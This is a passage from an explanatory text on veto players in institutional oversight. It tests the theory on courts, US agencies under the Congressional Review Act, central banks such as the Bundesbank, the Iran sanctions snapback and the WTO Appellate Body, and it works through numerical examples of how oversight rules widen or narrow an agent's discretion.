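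Governments' observations offer another way to distinguish the explanations. If the Court fears an override, opposition should matter most when enough governments join it to pass a new law. If the Court responds to good arguments, the effect of opposition should grow gradually as more governments join, and a well-argued submission from a small country could matter as much as one from a large country. If the Court fears defiance, the government that has to carry out the ruling should matter most, even if no other government supports it.

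The main obstacle is that most governments stay silent. In Hermansen and Šadl's data, the median case had only three observations, and only about a tenth of cases drew observations from more than a quarter of the governments. A declared majority large enough to override the Court is therefore very rare. Researchers and judges both have to guess what the silent governments would do.

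## Check the prediction against agencies and central banks

The prediction is harder to test on agencies than on courts because agencies' overseers have more ways to control them. A president usually appoints an agency's head and can often dismiss them, so an agency may follow the president's wishes even when Congress could never agree to reverse the agency's decisions. Central bankers have more protection, but it normally comes from a law that politicians can change.

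### A survey of federal executives

The 9/11 Commission urged Congress to put one committee in each chamber in charge of overseeing homeland security, but Congress left 108 committees and subcommittees overseeing the new department. *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, by Clinton, Lewis and Selin, examines whether Congress gains or loses influence over an agency when more committees oversee it.

They tried to survey all 6,690 officials who administered or managed federal programmes in 2007 and 2008. About a third replied, from 128 agencies and bureaus. Each official rated on a five-point scale how much influence various groups had over the agency's policy decisions. Subtracting the score for congressional committees from the score for the White House gave a measure from −4, where Congress dominates completely, to +4, where the White House does. The officials also estimated how many committees actively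 oversaw their agency, choosing from none, one or two, three or four, and so on up to nine or more.

The White House had more influence relative to Congress where more committees were involved. Across 95 agencies, each step up in the number of committees went with a rise of 0.22 points in this relative influence, or nearly a third of a standard deviation. Going from no committees to nine or more would lower Congress's influence from "a good bit" to "some" while the president's stayed the same. The 0.22 estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.44. Among officials in the same agency, the rise was only 0.07 points per step, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

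Workload could explain such a pattern, since an agency with many tasks might attract more committees and also be harder for Congress to follow. Clinton and colleagues therefore counted how many of 17 policy areas each agency's programmes covered. This count was not clearly related to the White House's influence and was only weakly related to the number of committees. They didn't measure expertise directly, but comparing officials within one agency removes the effect of any expertise the whole agency shares. That may be one reason the estimate is smaller in that comparison. Another is that one manager's guess at the number of committees is less accurate than an agency's average.

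Officials who saw the White House becoming more involved in their agency did not report more committees involved, so the survey gives little evidence that committees were responding to the president's influence.

Asking officials has an advantage over counting hearings or reversals, because an agency's managers probably know when it has dropped a plan for fear of a committee. But the same person supplied both answers, so a manager tired of conflicting demands from Congress might report many committees and also describe Congress as weak. The survey covers only one period, when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president in his second term.

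### Whether those committees acted as veto players

Even if the officials' perceptions were accurate, the result would not directly support the veto player argument. The survey compares Congress with the president and does not measure how far the agency got its own way. It also does not show which committees could have blocked a reversal.

The overseers' positions create another difficulty. Clinton and colleagues used voting records to place President Bush, the committees and the career officials of 30 agencies on one scale. Bush was more conservative than every agency and every committee. If he could veto any reversal, he could already protect a conservative policy without a committee's help. Adding a committee to his left could widen the agency's discretion only on the liberal side, and adding one between existing overseers would change nothing. The simple model therefore gives no reason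 to expect extra committees to help the White House in this Congress.

Coordination problems explain the result more easily. Seven committees need more time and staff to agree on a response than two do, even if all seven want the same thing. Each may also leave the work to the others, as in Gailmard's model of monitoring. Clinton and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from disagreement by comparing the effect of the number of committees with the effect of the spread of their positions. The number still mattered, but they detected no effect of the spread.

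That comparison is weak because 25 of the 30 agencies had at least one committee on each side of them. Too few agencies had committees that all leaned the same way for the data to show much about the effect of disagreement. But the veto player argument predicts that the overseers' spread matters, rather than their number, so this evidence favours the rival argument.

### How the Congressional Review Act works

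The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quick way to cancel agency rules, and Congress has used it. An agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. Members then have roughly 60 of the chambers' working days to introduce a resolution of disapproval and use the fast procedure. If a rule arrives too late in a session, the next session gets a new period to consider it. In 2026 this "lookback" provision probably covered rules submitted from about 19 August 2025, according to an estimate by the Congressional Research Service (2026).

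A disapproval resolution needs only a simple majority in each chamber, because opponents can't filibuster it in the Senate, as the Washington Examiner's *Tracking the repeal of Biden regulations through the Congressional Review Act* (2025) explains. The president can still veto it. If it becomes law, the rule is void and the agency can't issue a similar one without new legislation. The act also bars courts from reviewing a disapproval, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*.

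The overseers here can cancel a rule but cannot rewrite it, which affects how far an agency should go. Suppose the old rule is 50, the regulator wants 90, and the House, the Senate and the president want 35, 40 and 60. The regulator can set 70, because the president likes 70 as much as 50 and will veto a disapproval. If a new president wants 30, all three overseers prefer 50 to any stricter rule, so they would cancel a rule of 51 as readily as one of 70.

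A regulator that foresees this change gains nothing by being moderate. It may as well issue a rule of 70, which lasts until the overseers cancel it and might survive if Congress runs out of time. The ban on similar rules gives an agency a reason to hold back only if it expects another chance later. An agency can therefore predict its overseers perfectly and still have many rules cancelled, whereas in the basic model, where overseers can write a replacement, they never reverse a well-informed agent.

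### The record of disapprovals

By the end of Trump's first term, Congress and the president had used the act to repeal 17 rules, 16 of them under Trump, according to Ballotpedia's *Uses of the Congressional Review Act under the Trump administration*. They repealed three more under Biden and 22 in Trump's second term up to 11 December 2025. Presidents vetoed another 17 disapprovals, as Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* records. Sorted by which party controlled each institution at the time, the record up to that date is:

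| House | Senate | President | Years | Rules overturned | Disapprovals vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | Republican | Early 2001, 2003–06, 2017–18, 2025 | 39 | 0 |
| Democratic | Democratic | Democratic | 2009–10, 2021–22 | 3 | 0 |
| Republican | Republican | Democratic | 1996–2000, 2015–16 | 0 | 5 |
| Democratic | Democratic | Republican | 2007–08 | 0 | 0 |
| Republican | Democratic | Democratic | 2011–14, 2023–24 | 0 | 11 |
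| Democratic | Republican | Republican | 2019–20 | 0 | 1 |
| Republican | Democratic | Republican | Mid-2001 to 2002 | 0 | 0 |

All 42 reversals happened when one party held both chambers and the presidency, although control was divided for about three-fifths of the period. The vetoes are the most direct evidence of the effect of requiring another overseer's consent. Both chambers passed 59 disapprovals, and the president vetoed 17. If majorities in both chambers had been enough, as they originally were for ending a national emergency, the same votes would have overturned 59 rules instead of 42. This assumes that members would have voted the same way had they known the president could not veto the result.

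A chamber can protect a rule too. The House voted to cancel a rule that limited methane leaks from oil and gas wells on public land. In May 2017, three Republican senators joined the Democrats to stop the resolution by 51 votes to 49, even though their party controlled the Senate.

Party labels predict these votes only roughly. A Senate controlled by Democrats passed eleven disapprovals, because a few Democrats joined the Republicans and the act lets 30 senators force a resolution out of committee. Analysts who treated that Senate as a single Democratic veto player would have expected it to block all eleven.

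### What the record leaves open

All but one of the reversals struck down rules from a previous president's term. The exception was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's July 2017 rule on arbitration clauses in financial contracts. The bureau's director was an Obama appointee whom Trump could not freely dismiss. Every veto protected a rule from the vetoing president's own term.

This makes it hard to tell whether reversals need all three institutions to agree or mainly need a new president who dislikes the old one's rules. The presidency has changed parties five times since the act passed, in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, and each time the new president's party also controlled both chambers, if only briefly in 2001. So we have never seen a new president take over from the other party while that party controlled a chamber, which is the case that would best distinguish the two explanations.

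The five changes of party produced 1, 0, 16, 3 and 22 reversals. Agreement among the veto players makes reversal possible, but it explains little about how often they reverse rules. Floor time is one limit on the number of reversals. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center counted 67 resolutions introduced in 2017, including some duplicates, and only 15 became law that year. A new president can also have the agency rewrite a rule, which takes longer but needs no vote in Congress.

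The record is even less informative about rules that agencies never issued. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, so 42 reversals in almost thirty years could mean that agencies avoid provoking Congress or that Congress rarely cares. Researchers could test these explanations using the cutoff date for late rules. The next Congress can use the fast procedure only against rules finished after the cutoff. If agencies anticipate reversal, they should hurry their most contested rules through before the likely cutoff in an election year, especially when they expect the White House to change parties. An agency's expertise doesn't change on that date, so it couldn't explain such a rush.

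Congress can also change which actions the fast procedure covers. In 2025 Republicans wanted to cancel three Environmental Protection Agency waivers for California's vehicle emission standards. The Government Accountability Office had concluded that such waivers were not rules under the act. The Senate decided in a series of procedural votes on 21 May that they were, and it then passed all three resolutions to cancel them, Ballotpedia (2025) reports. None got 60 votes, so the filibuster could have protected the waivers against an ordinary bill. Trump signed the resolutions in June, and litigation was continuing in December. In an April 2026 commentary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Susan Dudley and Steve Balla wrote that Congress had begun using the act in unanticipated ways. An agency that relies on the filibuster for protection should allow for such uses.

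### The Bundesbank and the upper chamber

Politicians often want easier money before an election because it can lift employment and spending. A central bank that refuses risks losing its independence if the politicians can change the law that grants it. Lohmann argued in *Federalism and Central Bank Autonomy* (1992, revised 1998) that Germany's federal system protected its central bank, the Bundesbank, from this threat. The upper chamber, the Bundesrat, represents the state governments. When the opposition controlled it, the federal government would struggle to pass a law reducing the bank's independence.

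Suppose the bank wants the money supply to grow by 5 per cent and the government wants 9 per cent. For the government, changing the law would be as bad as missing its target by three points. If the government can change the law alone, the bank has to allow 6 per cent growth to keep it from doing so. If an opposition that doesn't want a boom must also agree to the change, the bank can hold growth at 5 per cent.

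Lohmann tested this with 115 quarterly observations of money growth from 1960 to 1989. One rival explanation was that money growth rises before every election. Another, from Roland Vaubel, was that members of the bank's council help their own party, so money growth speeds up before an election if the government's supporters hold a council majority and slows down otherwise. Lohmann concluded that the council consisted of non-partisan technocrats whose independence in practice rose and fell with party control of the federal veto points. Lohmann (1998) developed the theory separately, arguing that checks and balances can prevent pre-election booms even when central bankers are not unusually averse to inflation.

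Vaubel's *Comment on Susanne Lohmann* disputed the result. Lohmann's best-performing model used the number of Bundesrat votes supporting the government. But if the Bundesrat has a veto, only a majority there matters, so going from 15 votes to 18 makes no difference if the government needs 21. When Lohmann used a measure based on the majority, the model explained less than the simple assumption that money grows faster before every election. The number of votes might instead reflect the government's popularity. Vaubel suggests that central bankers who value their own prestige may avoid quarrelling with a popular government.

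Vaubel also doubted that the Bundesrat could block such a law. In 1962 the Constitutional Court had remarked, in another context, that the lower chamber could change the Bundesbank law without the Bundesrat's assent. Vaubel thought no government would have dared to abolish the bank's independence anyway, because voters would have punished it. In the example, this raises the penalty for changing the law from three points to four or more, so the bank can hold growth at 5 per cent whoever controls the Bundesrat.

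The evidence for Vaubel's own explanation is also thin. His explanation fits 13 of 15 pre-election periods from 1949 to 1994, and a fit at least that good would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But it fits seven of nine in the years that Lohmann studied, and a fit at least that good would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

The small number of elections is a problem for both of them. West Germany held only eight federal elections between 1960 and 1989, so the 115 observations contain far less information about elections than their number suggests. The opposition controlled the Bundesrat at three of the eight, in 1972, 1976 and 1980, and the same coalition was in government each time. Those years also brought two oil shocks and the end of fixed exchange rates against the dollar. Vaubel points out that Lohmann's estimates for the fixed exchange-rate periods have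 the opposite sign to the one most observers would expect, which suggests the model did not separate these influences well.

The history of the bank's legal independence supports Lohmann better. Berger and de Haan (1997) studied the origins of the Bundesbank law of 1957 and concluded that an unresolved dispute over federalism did most to preserve the autonomy the Allies had granted in 1948, though public opinion and political instability also played a part. Divisions among politicians thus helped keep an existing arrangement in place, even if the later effect on money growth is uncertain.

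### When legal independence lowers inflation

Comparing many countries avoids the problem of having few German elections to study. Keefer and Stasavage argued in *The limits of delegation* (2003) that veto players make monetary policy more credible when the government has delegated it to an independent central bank. Without such a bank, having several veto players may only make existing policy harder to change.

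Suppose inflation starts at 8 per cent and the bank, where there is one, wants 2 per cent:

| Who must agree to change policy | Inflation without an independent bank | Inflation with one |
|---|---|---|
| A party that wants 8 per cent | 8 | 8 |
| A party that wants 4 per cent | 4 | 4 |
| Both parties | 8 | 4 |

A single party gets what it wants whether or not the bank is independent, because it can overrule the bank. If two parties must agree and inflation starts at 8 per cent, it stays there because the first party refuses any cut. But if an independent bank moves first and brings inflation down to 4 per cent, the second party refuses to raise it again. Independence therefore lowers inflation only in the last row.

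To test such a claim, researchers estimate an *interaction*, which lets the effect of one variable depend on another. Here, legal independence should go with a larger fall in inflation where there are more veto players. Keefer and Stasavage found evidence that when there are several political veto players, delegation is more likely to make policy credible and politicians are less likely to replace the central bank's governor. Both effects were larger when the veto players' positions were further apart.

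The last finding matters because it concerns the spread of preferences rather than the number of overseers. Skilled staff or a light workload would give a bank the same advantages whether the governing parties were close together or far apart. The finding about governors also helps, since replacing a governor is a way of overruling the bank. If veto players were associated only with low inflation, the explanation could be that countries with more veto players have more prudent voters.

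Good institutions in general are a harder rival explanation to rule out. Countries with several veto players may also have reliable courts, a free press and officials who obey the law, any of which could make a promise of independence believable. Keefer and Stasavage argued in *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments* (2002) that veto players should make independent central banks more effective but should not affect exchange-rate pegs, under which a government promises to hold its currency at a fixed value. One plausible reason is that a government can often abandon a peg without asking a legislature. If good institutions were the real cause, they should make both promises more believable.

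### Later tests

Later studies agree that politics affects how well central bank independence works, but most don't isolate veto players. In *The Role of Political Institutions for the Effectiveness of Central Bank Independence*, Hielscher and Markwardt (2011) related the fall in average inflation between 1980–89 and 1998–2007 to the change in the bank's legal independence, scored from 0 to 1, within up to 69 countries. They let the effect vary with the size of the reform and the quality of the country's institutions. More independence lowered inflation only if the reform was large and the institutions were good.

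Hielscher and Markwardt illustrate the point with Chile and Venezuela. Both had average inflation of about 20 per cent in the 1980s and made similar reforms, raising their independence scores by 0.33 and 0.37. Chile's inflation then fell to around 3 per cent, but Venezuela's remained a problem. Chile scored much higher for political stability, the rule of law and democratic accountability. None of these measures counts veto players, so the comparison fits a general effect of good institutions at least as well as it fits the veto player argument. Hielscher and Markwardt also cite a 2008 study by Hayo and Voigt that matches the argument more closely. It found a significant link between independence and inflation only where checks and balances were strong enough.

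Two larger studies suggest that central bank independence has more effect in democracies. Bodea and Hicks, in *Price Stability and Central Bank Independence* (2014), used yearly data on 78 countries from 1973 to 2008. They argued that independence should restrain money growth in democracies, where an opposition exists and people can expose political interference. Their results supported the view that the effect depends on political institutions. Romelli (2025) covered 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and also found the strongest effects in democracies. Larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect on monetary discipline, and reforms did more in countries that had not reversed earlier ones.

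Romelli's finding about past reversals fits the idea that independence works when politicians can't easily reverse it. But whether a country is a democracy is a poor guide to how many veto players it has. New Zealand was a democracy when it made its central bank independent in 1989, but it had one chamber and a single-party government, so it had in effect one veto player. Inflation fell from about 6 per cent that year to below 3 per cent in 1991.

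New Zealand is consistent with the argument, because a governing party that wants low inflation will get it with or without other veto players. A test therefore needs to measure what the governing parties want as well as how many must agree. The most informative cases would be countries where a party that wants higher inflation gains or loses a coalition partner that could block it, while the courts, the press and the central bank's staff stay the same.

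## Change the oversight rules to narrow or widen discretion

An institution's designers can change how much discretion an agent has by deciding which overseers have to agree and what happens if they don't, even though they can't control what the overseers will want.

Suppose the regulator still wants 90 and the old rule is still 50, but there are now three overseers, who want 30, 60 and 75. The table compares several ways of organizing their oversight. Where a decision lapses after a set time, all three must still agree to replace it before then.

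| Oversight rule | Decisions that would last | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree on a replacement | 30 to 75 | 75 |
| Any two can agree on a replacement | 60 | 60 |
| One overseer has the final say | That overseer's ideal point | 30, 60 or 75 |
| Any overseer can cancel the decision and restore 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The decision lapses to 50 unless two overseers renew it | 50 to 70 | 70 |
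| The decision lapses to 50 unless all three renew it | 50 | 75 for one term, then 50 |
| All three must agree to cancel the decision and restore 50 | 10 to 100 | 90 |

### Fewer votes, or one overseer with the final say

If two votes are enough to replace the rule, the overseers at 30 and 60 will replace any rule above 60 with one at 60. This leaves the regulator no discretion, and the rule ends up 15 points lower than it would under unanimity.

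The main drawback of requiring two votes instead of unanimity is that policy becomes less stable. If an election replaces the overseer at 60 with one at 35, policy falls from 60 to 35 under the two-vote rule but stays at 75 under unanimity. Majority voting may also leave no stable outcome when the overseers decide several issues together.

Giving one overseer the final say avoids that problem and stops overseers from leaving the monitoring to each other, but the outcome then depends on which overseer is chosen. If it is the overseer at 75, this regulator gets the same outcome as under unanimity. A regulator that wanted 40 would do much worse, getting 75 instead of the 40 it could have had before. The arrangement also fails badly if the chosen overseer is careless or too close to the agent, since nobody else can step in.

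Either reform may be hard to adopt. The overseer at 75 gets exactly what it wants under unanimity, so it will block a change in the oversight rules if the change needs everyone's consent. The United Nations Security Council has this problem. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto substantive decisions. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) points out that removing this power would take an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five would have to ratify. Overseers are more likely to give up a veto before they know whom it will help.

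### Letting any overseer stop a decision

If any overseer can cancel the regulator's decision, the old rule of 50 stays. Only giving the overseer at 30 the final say would hold this regulator to a rule below 50.

This also blocks changes that most overseers want. The overseers at 60 and 75 would both prefer 60 to 50, but the overseer at 30 can block the change. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, let any member of its Council block action, and Security Council Report says this led to gridlock. The rule protects the old policy, so it is a poor safeguard if that policy was bad or is outdated. An agent may also get around the rule by using a different legal power, as President Trump did with tariffs.

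### Making decisions lapse

With a time limit, overseers who can't agree to reverse a decision can still end it by declining to renew it. If renewal takes all three votes, only 50 can last. The regulator will set 75, which will hold for one term before the rule returns to 50.

If two votes are enough, the overseers at 60 and 75 will renew anything from 50 to 70. The regulator can have 75 for one term and 50 afterwards, or 70 throughout. Over two terms, the first option averages 62.5 and the second 70, so a regulator that cares about both terms chooses 70, while one that expects to leave office after the first term chooses 75.

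Renewing decisions takes the overseers' time, and an overseer whose vote is needed can ask for an unrelated favour in return. Useful decisions may lapse because nobody renewed them in time. A time limit does not constrain an agent that can renew its own decisions, as US presidents can with national emergencies, or reissue them the day after they lapse.

### Choosing a different default

The default matters only if the overseers can cancel a decision or let it lapse. If any of the three can cancel, the regulator gets:

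| Default | Highest rule that nobody will cancel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 |

A default of 30 holds the regulator lowest. A default of 0 is harsher but restrains the regulator less, because the overseer at 30 dislikes it enough to accept 60 instead. A harsh default therefore restrains an agent only if the overseers can tolerate it themselves.

Budgets show how much this choice can matter. Tsebelis gives the example of a country where last year's allocations carry over if the legislature doesn't vote a new budget. Legislators there can refuse an increase without much risk. If spending stopped instead, they would probably accept a much larger budget than they wanted in order to avoid a shutdown.

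### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal changed the default so that a veto would not protect Iran. Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran was in effect the agent, since the other parties were reviewing its conduct.

A Security Council resolution normally needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Under that rule, once the Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran, Russia or China could have blocked any attempt to restore them, whatever Iran did.

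Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, avoided this (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015, which includes the full text). Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* sanctions relief, and its president had to propose one if no member had done so within ten days. If the Council didn't adopt one, the old sanctions came back automatically.

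Before a complaint, any one permanent member could use its veto to keep the sanctions off. After a complaint, the relief continued only if all five allowed it, so a single veto could end it.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom made such a complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to continue the relief (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). Nine members voted against and two abstained. The resolution fell five votes short, so nobody needed to use a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's terms by six months failed by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*,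 2025).

These votes show how much the default mattered. If restoring the sanctions had required a new resolution, the nine members who opposed the relief would have had just enough votes to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. Iran would then have kept its relief, even though no member's opinion had changed.

The mechanism was much less successful at keeping Iran within the deal. France's representative told the Council in September 2025 that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. China's representative blamed the United States, which had left the deal and put Iran under "maximum pressure", depriving it of the promised economic benefits. Whoever was at fault, a threat to withdraw relief is weak against a country that is getting little from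 it. The penalty was also all or nothing, so the overseers couldn't answer a small breach by restoring a few sanctions, and Iran had said from the start that it would treat even a partial return as grounds to stop complying.

The mechanism was also due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. After that, Russia or China could again have vetoed new sanctions, so the three European governments had until then to act without their agreement. The Europeans had offered to support an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

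Enforcing the restored sanctions has been harder than restoring them through the mechanism usually called snapback. Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". The old sanctions committee formally returned, but a year later it had no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

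Russia and China couldn't stop the Council from discussing the committee, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural questions. They lost the vote on this 11 to 2 in March 2026 (Reuters, *US and allies clash Russia and China over Iran nuclear program*, 2026). But extending the panel's mandate beyond 26 September 2026 took a substantive vote, which they could veto. They did so on 17 September, although 11 members supported the extension (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Russia and China could therefore block independent monitoring even though the sanctions had come back without their consent. The strength of an automatic default depends on how it is enforced, so the designers would have had to make the enforcement arrangements automatic too.

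### The World Trade Organization's judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gave its judges the strongest protection in the first table, under which all the overseers must agree to cancel a decision. Under the system it replaced in 1995, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every member accepted it, including the country that had lost. Under WTO rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. This rule covers the panels that first hear a dispute and the Appellate Body, which hears appeals.

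The country that won a WTO ruling would have to join in rejecting it, so a rejection is almost impossible. Members can also respond to a ruling by changing the underlying agreements, but that takes very broad agreement too. In the example, the overseer at 75 likes anything from 50 to 100 at least as much as the old rule of 50, so the regulator can choose 90, its preferred rule.

The United States complains that the judges used this freedom to go beyond what members had negotiated. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* gives the example of rulings on US cotton subsidies, which Brazil had challenged. Under the voting rule, judges could have gone too far without being corrected, but that doesn't show that they did, and a country that loses a case has its own reasons to call the ruling overreach.

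The United States couldn't reverse the rulings, but it could block the appointment of judges, which requires every WTO member's consent, and it has done so since 2017. As the judges' terms ended, the Appellate Body was left with too few to hear appeals. According to the EU, the WTO has not guaranteed binding, two-stage dispute settlement since 11 December 2019 (EEAS, *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting*, 2026). *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 23 June 2026 the United States blocked, for the 98th time, a request from 130 WTO members to fill the vacancies.

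The vacancies also weaken the panels. A losing country can appeal to the empty Appellate Body, which leaves the panel's ruling unresolved. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February 2026 after a panel ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act. The rule that protects rulings still exists, but it doesn't help once someone has appealed. The US government describes a proposal to consider another panel's report under that rule in future, "unless either party were to appeal the panel report first" (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). In practice, a losing country can again block a ruling, much as it could before 1995.

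Very strong protection may backfire. In the example, suppose the overseer at 30 can shut the regulator down, which restores the rule of 50, but losing the regulator's other work is as bad for this overseer as moving the rule 30 points further from its ideal. A rule of 90 is 60 points from that ideal. Shutting the regulator down is only as bad as a rule 50 points away, 20 for the restored rule and 30 for the lost work. The overseer therefore shuts the regulator down, and the policy ends up at 50.

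The regulator could have survived by stopping at 80. If any two overseers had been able to cancel its decision, it would have stopped at 70, and the overseer at 30 would have left it alone. A regulator that is likely to misjudge how much its overseers will tolerate may therefore do better with less protection from being overruled. This doesn't prove that WTO judges would have kept their court by ruling more cautiously, because nobody knows how much the United States would have tolerated. The judges may have thought that the law left them no choice.

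### Why overseers may want decisions to be hard to undo

An overseer may want to protect an agent even from the overseer's own interference, because people don't rely on a promise that is easy to break. Tsebelis notes that political scientists often want governments to be able to adapt to new conditions, while economists often want them to be able to commit to leaving private arrangements alone.

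Suppose a company is considering equipment that will pay for itself only if a rule stays in place for ten years. If the overseers have a 10 per cent chance of reversing the rule each year, the rule has a 35 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the yearly chance is 2 per cent, this rises to 82 per cent. The company might invest only in the second case. Overseers who want the investment therefore have a reason to make reversal difficult, even though they will lose some power to correct mistakes.

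The same argument supports independent central banks. Workers and lenders have more reason to believe politicians' promise of low inflation if those politicians can't easily overrule the bank. Keefer and Stasavage's findings fit this argument.

A system that makes good policies hard to undo also protects bad ones. Tsebelis cites Robert Franzese's finding that rich countries with many veto players tended to keep whatever budget pattern they already had, which meant high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. Daniel Treisman found something similar for inflation in 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. Federal systems helped to lock in low inflation, mostly in developed countries, and high inflation, mostly in developing ones. These patterns fit the idea that veto players preserve policies and count against the idea that they improve them.

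### When dividing power makes policy more extreme

A common argument for dividing power is that laws become more moderate when more people have to accept them. Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, accepts that this happens but adds that the same vetoes make it harder for a party's opponents to repeal an extreme law once the party has passed it. A party that briefly controls every veto therefore has less reason to compromise.

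In Stephenson's numerical example, the Left party wants a law that would be worth 4 to it and would harm the Right party by 2. Passing any law takes time and effort worth 2 to Left, and repealing one takes time and effort worth 0.5 to Right. Left can soften the law, but each point of harm this spares Right also reduces Left's benefit by a point. One election takes place before Left can pass the law and another before Right can repeal it. The law's benefits and harms arrive only after that.

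Right would lose 2 by living with the full law and only 0.5 by repealing it, so it will repeal the law if it gets the chance. If Left softens the law until Right loses only 0.5 by living with it, Right has no reason to repeal it. The softened law is therefore worth 4 − 1.5 − 2, or 0.5, to Left, whoever wins the second election.

Suppose there is only one lawmaking body, and each party has an equal chance of winning control of it. Right will be able to repeal the full law half the time. The full law is then worth 4 × ½ − 2 = 0 to Left, so Left passes the softened law instead.

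Now add a second body, with each party equally likely to win it, independently of the first. Right can repeal a law only if it wins both, which happens a quarter of the time. The full law is now worth 4 × ¾ − 2, or 1, so Left passes it if it controls both bodies. The same calculation works for three:

| Lawmaking bodies | Chance that Left controls them all | What Left then passes | Chance that Right can repeal it later | Right's average loss from the policy |
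|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 2 | The softened law | 1 in 2, but it has no reason to | 0.25 |
| Two | 1 in 4 | The full law | 1 in 4 | 0.375 |
| Three | 1 in 8 | The full law | 1 in 8 | 0.22 |

Adding a second body halves Left's chance of passing a law alone, but Right loses more on average because the law hurts Right four times as much and usually survives. Adding a third body makes such laws rare enough that Right's average loss falls again. So policy can become more extreme when power is divided a little, then more moderate as it is divided further.

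The result holds only if the threat of repeal is strong enough to make Left compromise. If repeal were very difficult, or if Left got most of what it wanted before the next election, Left would pass the full law even with a single body, and extra vetoes would only reduce its chances. The model also assumes that passing an extreme law doesn't affect the next election. If it lost Left votes, Left would have another reason to hold back.

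Stephenson doesn't claim the effect is large in practice. The American evidence is mixed but gives some support for the effect. One study found that laws passed under divided government last longer than those passed when one party controls everything, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. Some studies that compare countries find fewer new laws where there are more veto players, but most of them fit a straight line to the data, which would miss an effect that rises and then falls. Counting laws also doesn't show how extreme they are.

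The argument concerns legislators, but it also applies to agencies. A party that expects later overseers to be divided can give an agency an extreme mandate, or appoint an extreme head for a long term, knowing that its opponents will struggle to undo either. Time limits would reduce this temptation, and Stephenson notes that the result doesn't apply to laws that legislators must regularly renew. But time limits also give less assurance to a company that needs a rule to last ten years.

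### Different rules for different subjects

One way to handle this conflict is to use different rules for different decisions. Tsebelis observes that a country may want to act quickly in foreign policy but keep its economic policy stable, and that a single set of veto players can't provide both. The country can either accept that its institutions will sometimes work badly or create exceptions for particular subjects.

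The exceptions can remove or add veto players. In the United States, Congress and the president have left monetary policy to an independent agency. In Scandinavia, where a government can often act alone, employers and unions also take part in wage decisions, which adds veto players in an area where people want stability.

The American example combines two kinds of rule. The central bank can change interest rates quickly because it needs nobody's approval, and it can do so with some confidence because Congress and the president would ordinarily have to agree to change the law that protects it. A designer could instead let an agency issue temporary safety orders on its own, which lapse after a few months, while its long-term standards stay in force until all its overseers agree to change them.

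Such divisions work only if the agent can't choose which category a decision falls into. Otherwise the agency in the example could make a temporary order harder to overturn by calling it a long-term standard, just as the EU's Court of Justice can make a ruling harder to overturn by basing it on a treaty. Another body therefore has to decide which procedure applies, and it may be able to remove the agent's protection without anyone else's consent.
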